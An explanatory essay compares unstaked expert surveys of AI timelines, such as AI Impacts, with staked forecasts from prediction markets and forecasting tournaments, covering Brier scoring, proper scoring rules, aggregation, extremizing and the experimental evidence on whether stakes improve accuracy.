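# Testing Expert Predictions About AI Against Prediction Markets and Forecasting Tournaments

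## The two kinds of forecast and three ways to compare them

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern timelines (when AI will reach some level of ability) and capabilities (what it will be able to do by a given date). Many of the best-known predictions come from experts, people whom survey organisers or journalists choose for their knowledge of the subject. These experts usually have nothing to gain or lose from the accuracy of their answers. Other forecasts come from people with a stake in being accurate, who either trade on prediction markets or compete in forecasting tournaments. Prediction markets are exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. In forecasting tournaments, contestants state probabilities and the organiser ranks or pays them by accuracy. Comparing the two kinds of forecast is a way to check expert predictions without relying on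 more expert opinion.

Expert surveys and forecasting platforms often disagree. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had 1,580 respondents and gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In early 2026, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a looser term for AI of roughly human breadth) by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and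 colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found a similar split. The central estimates of prediction markets and computing-trend models were in the 2030s, compared with 2047 in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The stake may not explain the nine-year gap between the survey's 2042 and Metaculus's 2033, because the forecasts differ in other ways. Metaculus users need not be AI researchers, Metaculus's definition of AGI differs from HLMI, and the survey answers were more than a year older than the Metaculus figure. That time difference alone could matter a good deal, since the survey's 50% date moved five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042, between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

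### Who makes the forecasts, and for what reward

A forecast is staked if its accuracy affects the forecaster's money, prizes or ranked score, and unstaked otherwise.

The AI Impacts surveys are the standard example of unstaked forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. Those who got a timeline question gave three pairs of year and probability, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves into one aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill.

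AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions sending $50 each to about 2,000 people to raise the response rate. But a respondent who answered 2030 received the same amount as one who answered 2130, so the payment was not a stake in the forecast's accuracy.

A prediction market pays traders according to the outcome of an event. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) describes the large markets as exchanges that connect traders betting "yes" with traders betting "no". One contract on the US exchange Kalshi concerns which company will have the best AI at the end of 2026. It pays $1 if the chosen company's model leads LM Arena, a public ranking built from votes between pairs of anonymous model answers, and nothing otherwise. By mid-August 2026 traders had put more than $8.7 million into this market, and Anthropic's Claude stood at about 66%, as Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre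 quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported. Someone who buys Claude at 66 cents makes 34 cents if Claude leads and loses 66 cents if it does not. A buyer who believes the true chance is 75% therefore expects to gain 0.75 × 34 − 0.25 × 66 = 9 cents a contract, before fees. A buyer who believes it is 66% expects to gain nothing and has no reason to trade. People therefore read the price as a probability, though this reading needs correction for distant events.

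Tournament contestants don't need a trading partner. They submit probabilities, and the organiser scores them once the outcomes are known. Researchers also used tournaments to identify superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their past accuracy, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, rather than for their knowledge of AI. Contestants no longer have to be human. Two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and AI-assisted trading is spreading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket.

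Asterisk (2026) sorts the main platforms by what their users can lose. Users stake real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, play money on Manifold, and no money on Metaculus, where they compete for a ranked score and sometimes a prize. Even on the real-money platforms, the stakes in AI questions are fairly small. Asterisk counted dozens of markets on which lab will have the top model, with $25 million in combined trading. The platforms that host them handle billions of dollars a month, mostly in bets on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices.

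Reputation is a weaker stake than any of these, so public predictions backed only by reputation count as unstaked. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, and no rule penalized him for the miss. The head of an AI company can also gain from being believed whether or not the prediction is accurate, because investors and regulators may react to it on the day it appears, years before anyone can check it.

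### Scoring a probability forecast

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. Scoring it requires a resolution, which is a ruling on the outcome under criteria the organiser set in advance. The horizon is the time from forecast to resolution. The criteria have to come first because people who disagree about whether an event has happened, as AI researchers do about AGI, cannot settle who predicted it well. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reported that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, while 24.3% expected it within two years.

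The usual score is the Brier score, the squared error of the probability. If q is the forecast, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (q − x)²

and lower is better. Suppose a survey gives 60%, and a tournament 80%, to the event that some AI model passes a certain benchmark by December. If a model passes, the survey scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and the tournament (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If none does, the survey scores 0.36 and the tournament 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. On this scale the worst possible score is 1. Some authors add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every figure and makes the worst score 2, so a Brier score quoted without its scale can mislead by a factor of two.

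Squaring the error has a purpose. Take a forecaster who truly believes the chance is p but reports q. On the scale that runs to 1, the score this person expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported probability q. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for reporting something other than one's belief, and it is zero only when q = p. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, a difference of 0.2² = 0.04.

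A tournament that scored forecasts by absolute error, the distance between q and x, would reward people for claiming more certainty than they have. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they report 70%, but only 0.30 if they report 100%.

The formula also shows that the Brier score barely penalizes small departures from a forecaster's true belief. Reporting 75% instead of 70% worsens the expected score by 0.0025, which hardly anyone would notice. A proper rule keeps people honest only if their reward follows the score itself. When a single prize goes to the top scorer out of a thousand, a contestant can improve their chance of winning by reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe.

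Calibration is a different property. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose five of ten questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% on five of the questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% on the other five, one of which does. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because their forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

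### The direct, yardstick and transfer tests

There are three ways to compare an expert prediction with a staked forecast, each with its own assumptions.

The direct test scores both forecasts on the same resolved questions. Both sides must forecast at about the same time, since a later forecaster has seen more news, and there must be enough questions for luck to even out. The questions must be the same because even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance, so a group that answers easier questions can score better without being more skilled. Shared questions are hard to find. Asterisk's analysis began with about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and kept 6,797 as potentially useful, but too few questions matched those on Manifold and Metaculus to compare real money with play money or no money.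 The direct test also can't be used on questions that are still open, which include the predictions people most want to check.

The yardstick test, used for open questions, treats the staked forecast as the standard and measures how far the expert forecast lies from it. Anyone who reads the Metaculus date of 2033 and concludes that the surveyed researchers are nine years too late is applying it. The test makes the large assumption that the staked forecast is the more accurate of the two on this subject and at this horizon. Suppose a survey gives an event 15%, a market gives it 40%, and the best probability anyone could have reached on the evidence is 25%. Measured against the market, the survey is off by 25 points. Measured against the 25%, the survey's expected penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 and the market's is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the survey is the better forecast. One would want to see the track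 record of staked forecasts before relying on them as the standard, and on AGI they have little. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Agreement between the two forecasts also proves less than it seems to, because traders and tournament contestants can read the expert surveys and may simply copy them.

The transfer test uses a forecaster's short-range record to judge their long-range forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, gives an example in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. As a group, participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence, counting only cognitive tasks,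 was 2030. By the transfer test, their accuracy on benchmarks suggests that the 2030 date may also be right.

That inference holds only if the skill that predicts next year's benchmarks also predicts the arrival of HLMI, and if people with different long-range views get different short-range scores. Otherwise, short-range scores can't show whose long-range view is more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found little difference in scores on the 2025 questions. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the gap was not statistically significant. Whether skill carries over is also uncertain for AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats how far that success extends to other types of questions as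 an open problem.

### Separating the stake from the forecaster

All three tests can show that one forecast is better than another, or at least different. None can show that the stake is the reason, because a survey of researchers and a prediction market differ both in who answers and in what they stand to gain or lose. The table sorts the main sources of AI forecasts by these two factors and includes two sources not yet introduced. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which mentions no reward for accuracy in its account of the spring 2026 round. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a 2022 contest with prizes, run by the same institute, in which both experts and superforecasters took part.

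| | Unstaked | Staked |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert** | AI Impacts surveys; LEAP (experts); public predictions by company heads | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (experts) |
| **Generalist** | LEAP (superforecasters, general public) | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (superforecasters); Metaculus; Manifold; Kalshi; Polymarket |

The staked generalist cell may include some experts, since AI researchers can also trade on Kalshi or forecast on Metaculus. The platforms are in that cell because nobody selects their users for expertise.

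The popular comparison, AI Impacts against Metaculus or a market, runs diagonally across the table, so it changes both who is answering and whether they have a stake. Suppose unstaked experts have a Brier score of 0.20 on the scale that runs to 1, staked experts 0.18, unstaked generalists 0.17 and staked generalists 0.15. The diagonal gap is 0.05, of which 0.02 comes from the stake and 0.03 from who is answering. A reader who attributed the whole gap to money would overstate its effect.

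A fair test of the stake compares forecasts within one row, while a fair test of expertise compares them within one column, as LEAP does by asking experts and superforecasters the same question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median AGI dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. This three-year gap is small compared with the nine-year gap between AI Impacts and Metaculus. The stake doesn't necessarily explain the other six years, because LEAP uses its own definition of AGI and its superforecasters are a different group from the Metaculus forecasters.

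The cleanest design gives a single pool of people the same questions on the same day and pays a random half of them for accuracy. This measures how a stake changes the answers of a fixed group, but its effect on who chooses to answer has to be measured some other way. In a market, people who think they know nothing can stay out, and those who believe the price is wrong have a reason to trade, whereas a survey is sent to everyone on a list.

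## Whether a stake makes forecasts more accurate

Researchers have run several large experiments on staked forecasts. Most of them compare a market with a poll, and a market differs from a poll in more than its reward. A stake can affect a forecast in four ways:

- It may raise effort, so that people read more before answering and revise when news arrives.
- It may improve honesty, so that people report what they believe even when another answer would suit them better.
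- It may change who takes part.
- In a market, it changes how much each opinion counts, because a trader who bets $1,000 moves the price further than one who bets $10.

A stake can change individual answers by affecting how much effort forecasters make and how honestly they answer. It can also affect who participates and how much weight each answer gets, which can change the aggregate even if nobody changes their mind. Anyone who has a survey's raw answers can reweight them later, but can't add research that the respondents never did. To learn what a stake does, an experiment has to vary one of these four things while holding some of the others fixed.

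### Trading compared with asking

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared trading with asking for forecasts directly, using the same group of people for both. Their data come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a play-money prediction market. The researchers analyzed 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days. One was whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, before 2014.

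Traders had to state a probability for the event before the website would confirm an order. Each trade therefore came with a belief stated by the same person, at the same moment, with the same prices on the screen. Comparing the trades with the stated beliefs holds the participants constant, and largely holds their effort constant too, since whatever people learned for a trade also informed the belief they stated with it. The two methods still differ in how people express an opinion and how much each opinion counts.

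The stake in this market was a ranked score. Everyone who traded on at least 25 events received a $250 gift card regardless of accuracy, while the best traders could win a place on the leaderboard and an invitation to join the superforecasters. The experiment therefore compares trading in a market with asking people for their forecasts, and it can't show what effect a cash stake would have on accuracy.

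Participants received no reward for their stated beliefs, but they mostly took the question seriously. Only 16% of orders would have lost money if the trader's own stated belief had been right. People with more accurate beliefs also tended to earn more in the market (a correlation of 0.55). Dana and colleagues then combined the beliefs in increasingly elaborate ways and scored each aggregate against the market price.

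| Forecast | Brier score (scale to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain mean of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Recent, weighted beliefs, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the 0.210 belief aggregate | 0.210 |

The market price beat the plain mean of people's stated beliefs by 0.056, but combining the same people's beliefs in a better way removed the whole deficit. The final belief aggregate did not differ significantly from the price (p = 0.15). Its advantage over the price is equivalent to assigning the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%.

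The average of prices and beliefs was more accurate than prices alone (p = 0.004), and did better on 85% of the questions. It scored the same as beliefs alone, but its advantage over prices varied less from question to question, which makes the difference easier to distinguish from luck. Dana and colleagues conclude that the traders' stated beliefs contained information missing from the price, although in theory a market price already reflects everything its traders know. Some of the gain may come simply from averaging two imperfect measures of the same opinion, which cancels part of the error in each.

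The result also depended on the horizon. In the first half of a question's life, beliefs did better than prices, scoring 0.232 against 0.271. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. In a regression by Dana and colleagues, prices lead by 0.042 just before resolution if the market has no gap between the best buying and selling offers. That lead shrinks by 0.014 for each month of horizon, so the two methods tie at about three months. Wide gaps between offers, a sign of thin trading, also favoured beliefs. These data give no reason to expect prices to gain an advantage as the horizon lengthens, although predictions about AI timelines have horizons of years, far outside the range of the data.

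### How the aggregate improved

Dropping old answers improved the score by 0.034. An answer given two months ago doesn't reflect the news since then, but a plain mean counts it as heavily as one given this morning. A market price mostly avoids this problem because it comes from the latest trade.

Accuracy weighting improved the score by a further 0.032. The project gave each forecaster a weight between 0.1 and 1 based on their Brier scores on resolved questions, then raised the weight to the fourth power. Someone with a weight of 0.5 therefore counted for one sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and someone with a weight of 0.1 for one ten-thousandth. Markets also weight people by accuracy, but more roughly, because traders who win can place larger orders and traders who lose run out of money. Influence in a market also depends on how much people trade. The ten most active of the 535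 participants placed about a third of all orders.

The last step, extremizing, pushes the aggregate towards 0 or 1. If p is the aggregate before the adjustment, the new forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number above 1. Dana and colleagues used a = 2, which turns 70% into 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

Extremizing can be justified when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that alone supports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, which is also about 84%. The mean of the two forecasts is still 70%, because neither person knows what the other found. If both had read the same article, though, 70% would be correct and extremizing would make the aggregate overconfident. The right value of a therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters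 share, and has to be estimated from earlier questions. The project estimated all three adjustments from previous years' data, so the score of 0.210 does not come from tuning the method to the 113 questions. Extremizing contributed the least of the three, 0.007.

### Markets against scored polls

The participants in this experiment could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, which may have made those beliefs more accurate. An earlier experiment from the same project avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to separate groups, which forecast in a market, in polls they answered alone, or in polls they answered in teams. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports on this experiment, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. None of them were superforecasters, whom the project had moved to another group,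 according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

Both sides had a stake, because the project ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain mean of the poll forecasts. The team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, the same pattern that Dana and colleagues found. Information sharing may have contributed to the win as well as better aggregation, because team members could share what they knew, while traders mostly learned from one another through prices.

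Even among markets with identical stakes, the trading rules affect accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared two designs that ran side by side in the project's third season, with more than 1,300 randomly assigned traders and 147 questions. In a continuous double auction, a trade happens only when one person's offer to buy meets another's offer to sell. In the other design, an automated market maker always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after every purchase. With the project's settings, buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to $59.87. The automated design scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The difference, 0.034, is twice the gap between prices and the best belief aggregate in the 2019 experiment. The auction did worst on questions with few traders.

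The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice between a market and a poll. In the fourth season, the project ran both systems twice, once with superforecasters and once with a crowd of other forecasters more than three times as large. Atanasov and colleagues report these scores on 136 questions, again on the scale to 2:

| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Other forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
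| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

On average, using superforecasters improved the score by 0.045. Using a poll instead of a market improved it by 0.015, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even the plain mean of the superforecasters' poll answers, which scored 0.166, beat the fully weighted aggregate of the larger crowd.

Pay cannot explain the superforecasters' advantage, because everyone who made at least 25 forecasts received the same flat gift certificate, apart from a bonus for returning. But the comparison doesn't isolate individual skill, because superforecasters had more practice, had attended workshops together, and in some cases chose whether to join the market or the poll.

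A stake filters out some weak forecasters when losing traders give up, but earnings are a noisy measure of skill. Atanasov and colleagues compared the rankings of ordinary forecasters from one season to the next and found a correlation of 0.38 for poll scores and only 0.20 for market earnings. One large, lucky bet can greatly raise a trader's earnings, whereas a Brier score limits how much any single question counts. Surveys of AI researchers instead select people by their publications. Atanasov and colleagues report that earlier research found surprisingly little relation between forecasting accuracy and education, professional experience or eminence.

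### Real money against play money

The Good Judgment Project never paid people according to their accuracy, so its experiments don't show whether cash improves forecasts. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested this by comparing two public websites on 208 American football games. Traders on TradeSports bet their own money, with an average of $7,530 traded per game contract, while traders on NewsFutures used play money. For each game, the researchers used the last price before noon on game day.

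The two markets were equally accurate. The researchers' quadratic scores convert to a Brier score of 0.219 for each site, on the 0-to-1 scale. They also entered both markets' prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After fourteen weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th. The average of the human entries would have ranked 39th, with a Brier score of about 0.227.

NewsFutures traders also had a stake, so this result doesn't show that stakes are useless. They competed for status, and the site let its richest players bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, though traders couldn't lose anything of their own. People also chose which site to join, so the study didn't hold participation fixed.

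Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research. Play money may weight traders' opinions better, because traders can get rich on a play-money site only by predicting well, whereas a real bettor's wealth may come from a salary or an inheritance. A tie between the two sites is consistent with this explanation, but also with neither effect existing.

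Football is also an easy setting for a play-money market because newspapers analyse every team, large betting markets already exist, and fans follow the sport for pleasure. Goel, Reeves and colleagues' *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), which covers several thousand sports and film events, found that betting markets had only a tiny edge over opinion polls on football, according to Dana and colleagues' summary. A later statistical comparison of real-money and play-money markets found that real money was significantly more accurate on questions outside sport. AI questions are outside sport, and many need more research than a football game does, so the football result is weak evidence that play money would do as well on them.

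### Experts who answered a survey and then traded

The closest parallel to a survey of AI researchers comes from attempts to predict whether published scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled four such projects, which covered 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The forecasters, mostly researchers in those fields, first answered a survey about each finding's chance of replicating, then traded on the same findings for 10 days to two weeks. Organisers converted the tokens that traders won into money. Gordon and colleagues describe no such reward for the survey answers. They kept only the answers of people who also traded, so both sets of forecasts come from the same experts.

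If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a "yes", the market was right on 73% of the findings and the plain survey mean on 66%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). The market's average absolute error was significantly lower (0.384 against 0.423). However, absolute error favours overconfident forecasts, and the market's forecasts were more extreme than the survey's.

The averages, spreads and correlations that Gordon and colleagues report give estimated Brier scores of about 0.19 for the market and 0.205 for the survey, on the scale from 0 to 1. The market is still more accurate under this proper scoring rule, but only by about 0.015.

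Weighting may explain part of that margin. When Gordon and colleagues replaced the survey mean with the share of respondents who thought replication more likely than not, the survey's absolute error fell to 0.39, close to the market's 0.384. This alternative makes the forecasts more extreme, so absolute error overstates its accuracy as well. Timing may explain another part, because traders had days after the survey to reconsider and to watch one another's prices. The money may have made people think harder during those days, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the extra time and information under this design.

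Having money at stake did not remove a bias that the experts shared. On average, market prices implied a 63% chance that a finding would replicate and survey answers implied 61%, but only 49% of the findings did. If most people in a field are too optimistic, few traders are left to bet against them, so the market price is too high as well. Similarly, a market on AI in which researchers and enthusiasts do most of the trading might not correct an error that both groups share.

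Other replication projects support the same conclusion. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports results from a prediction market and a survey that did reward accuracy. Both scored 0.61 on an accuracy measure where higher is better. A forecast based only on the strength of the original statistical evidence scored 0.64, though the margins of error overlap widely.

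Stakes also don't help when nobody has the relevant knowledge. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants forecast the results of 22 new hypothesis tests in a social science programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The paper found little evidence that researchers could predict the results by either method. Unlike forecasters in the replication projects, they had no earlier result to learn from. The sample is small, but the case is relevant to AI timelines because HLMI has never arrived before, so forecasters have no earlier case from which to estimate how long it takes.

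### When the reward distorts the answer

Even a proper scoring rule may not make people honest in practice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested one in the laboratory. They told students the chance that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one and asked them to report that chance, so an honest answer only required repeating the number.

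The reward was a chance to win $8. A student who reported a probability q for red won with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue, which is 1 minus the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose the true chance of red is 80%. An honest report of 80% wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning by one percentage point but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue by fifteen points.

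Many students took that kind of trade. Among those who saw the winning chances attached to each possible answer, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group told only that honesty gave the best chance of winning. The difference was greatest when the true chance was not 50%. In those cases, 52.8% of reports were false in the first group and 20.3% in the second, and the additional false answers tended towards 50%. Another group was not shown its winning chances at the start but saw them after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

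All these groups were offered the same reward, so the experiment isolates the effect of knowing exactly how the reward works. It doesn't compare paid answers with unpaid ones, but Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which rewarding accuracy produced better reports than not rewarding it. Together, the results suggest that a modest reward can help, but that explaining the payoffs in detail may tempt people to hedge.

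Pulling forecasts towards the middle distorts those of unlikely events most. Someone who believes an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports 11% loses only 0.1² = 0.01 in expected score, even though the reported probability is eleven times what they believe. Prizes that go only to the top scorers encourage extreme answers instead. A staked forecast can therefore be less honest than an unstaked one if the unstaked forecaster has no reason to lie.

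### What this means for surveys about AI

A plain mean or median of survey answers collected once and published later resembles the weakest forecast in Dana and colleagues' experiment. The answers to the 2024 AI Impacts survey were 21 months old when it appeared, and the 2023 aggregate took no account of anyone's past accuracy. If a market or Metaculus proves more accurate than such a survey, the age of the answers and the lack of weighting could explain the whole difference, even if the respondents knew as much as the traders and answered just as sincerely.

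A new survey round would replace the old answers, but accuracy weights would be harder to add. They need a record of resolved forecasts for each respondent, so an organiser would have to add short-range questions and return to the same people after those questions resolve. Extremizing wouldn't change the year by which the aggregate gives HLMI an even chance, because its formula leaves 50% at 50%. It therefore cannot explain any of the gap between the survey's headline date and Metaculus's. It would change the probabilities for other years. With a = 2, a 30% chance of HLMI by some earlier date would fall to about 16%. That adjustment could be too large, since AI researchers read many of the same papers and use the same models.

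Aggregation may not be the only reason these forecasts were accurate, however. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers took about two hours of tests before they could take part, and they competed for rank and could revise their forecasts for months. The work they did to trade well also improved their unrewarded beliefs. A researcher who fills in a survey once has no such reason to prepare, and none of these experiments measures how much that reduces accuracy. The replication projects come closest, with a gap of about 0.015 between surveyed and trading experts. But those respondents went on to trade, and they were judging specific experiments in their own fields. Low effort could reduce accuracy more on a question such as when machines will outperform people at every task.

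Honesty is a greater concern for public predictions than for surveys. Dana and colleagues warn that stated beliefs may be unreliable when people want to misreport them. Their volunteers had no reason to do so, but the head of an AI company who is raising money may have one. None of these experiments included forecasters who would profit from being believed, so they cannot show how much betting money on their predictions would improve such forecasters' accuracy.

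## Choosing the staked forecast to compare with

Someone testing an expert prediction about AI can often choose between several staked forecasts, such as a Kalshi price, a Metaculus median and a tournament result. Some of these are poor comparisons, because a badly designed reward can encourage people to misstate their beliefs, and a market can outperform experts for reasons unrelated to the experts' judgement. The table gives four checks for choosing a forecast.

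| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Honest reports earn the best reward | Only the top few places earn anything, and the contest has few questions |
| Enough informed people took part | A few accounts made most of the trades or forecasts, or nobody who took part knows much about AI |
| Traders had the same information as the expert | The price jumps without any public news, often on large bets from new accounts |
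| The two forecasts are independent | One moves towards the other soon after the other appears |

### Prizes for first place

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to show why a prize for first place alone encourages exaggeration. A forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18 (on the 0-to-1 scale).

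The problem is more general than this example. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival as well as score well typically do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

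Asking more questions reduces the incentive to exaggerate. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds on every question and competed against 30 others for a top-three place. With five questions, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of the answers. Beyond about ten questions, the benefit of distorting any single answer was much smaller.

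More questions don't guarantee honesty, though. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a contestant who is far ahead can gain by hedging towards rivals' forecasts, however many questions there are. Suppose a contest has 12 questions, the best forecaster correctly puts 90% on one side of each, and everyone else says 50%. If the best forecaster reports 90%, they win as long as no more than three questions go the other way, which happens 97.4% of the time. If they report 70%, they still win if four do, which raises their chance of winning to 99.6%. Weaker contestants have the opposite incentive, because only an unusual result can put them in first place. To correct for both distortions, a reader would need to know which contestants expected to be ahead.

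Exaggeration may harm the accuracy of the aggregate less than that of the individual forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a plain average can be more accurate when the forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest. Exaggeration has some of the same effect as extremizing, which moves the average closer to 0% or 100%. If the organiser also extremizes the average, the result may be too extreme.

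Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no fixed rule for picking a single winner can always make honesty the strictly best choice. Their remedy is a lottery in which accuracy improves the odds. With two contestants and one event, each contestant's chance of winning can be set at

1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score) / 2

The woman who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honest reporting improves her chance only slightly, and luck still decides the winner almost entirely. A version for many questions holds a separate lottery on each one and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. However, this version guarantees honesty only if the outcomes of the questions are independent. Outcomes of questions about AI often aren't,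 since one strong new model can pass several benchmarks at once.

Sempere and Lawsen recommend lotteries too, as well as prizes that cover many questions, rewards for groups that share information, and anonymity for winners so that fame doesn't become the prize. The Metaculus Cup has a simpler approach, and in summer 2026 its human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, according to the Hindustan Times. A contestant could therefore earn money without finishing first, though the prestige of winning still goes to one entrant.

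### Scores that reward early answers

Some platforms have used a scoring rule that is improper even without a top prize. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen found one on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site where the operator recruits superforecasters. The site averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the score for the whole question came from only the few days before the event.

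Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise can't happen, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks determine the entire score. If it doesn't, they determine only 2/52 of it. The report that gives the best expected score for those two weeks is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

even though the true chance is 10%. Questions about whether a company will release a model by some date have a similar structure. The remedy is to give an early resolution only the weight of the time that has actually passed, as Metaculus does.

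The same flaw affected the IARPA tournament, which produced much of the evidence that scored polls can match markets. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA at the time, but that other participants voted not to fix it. Sempere and Lawsen think the flaw probably had little effect on the project's findings.

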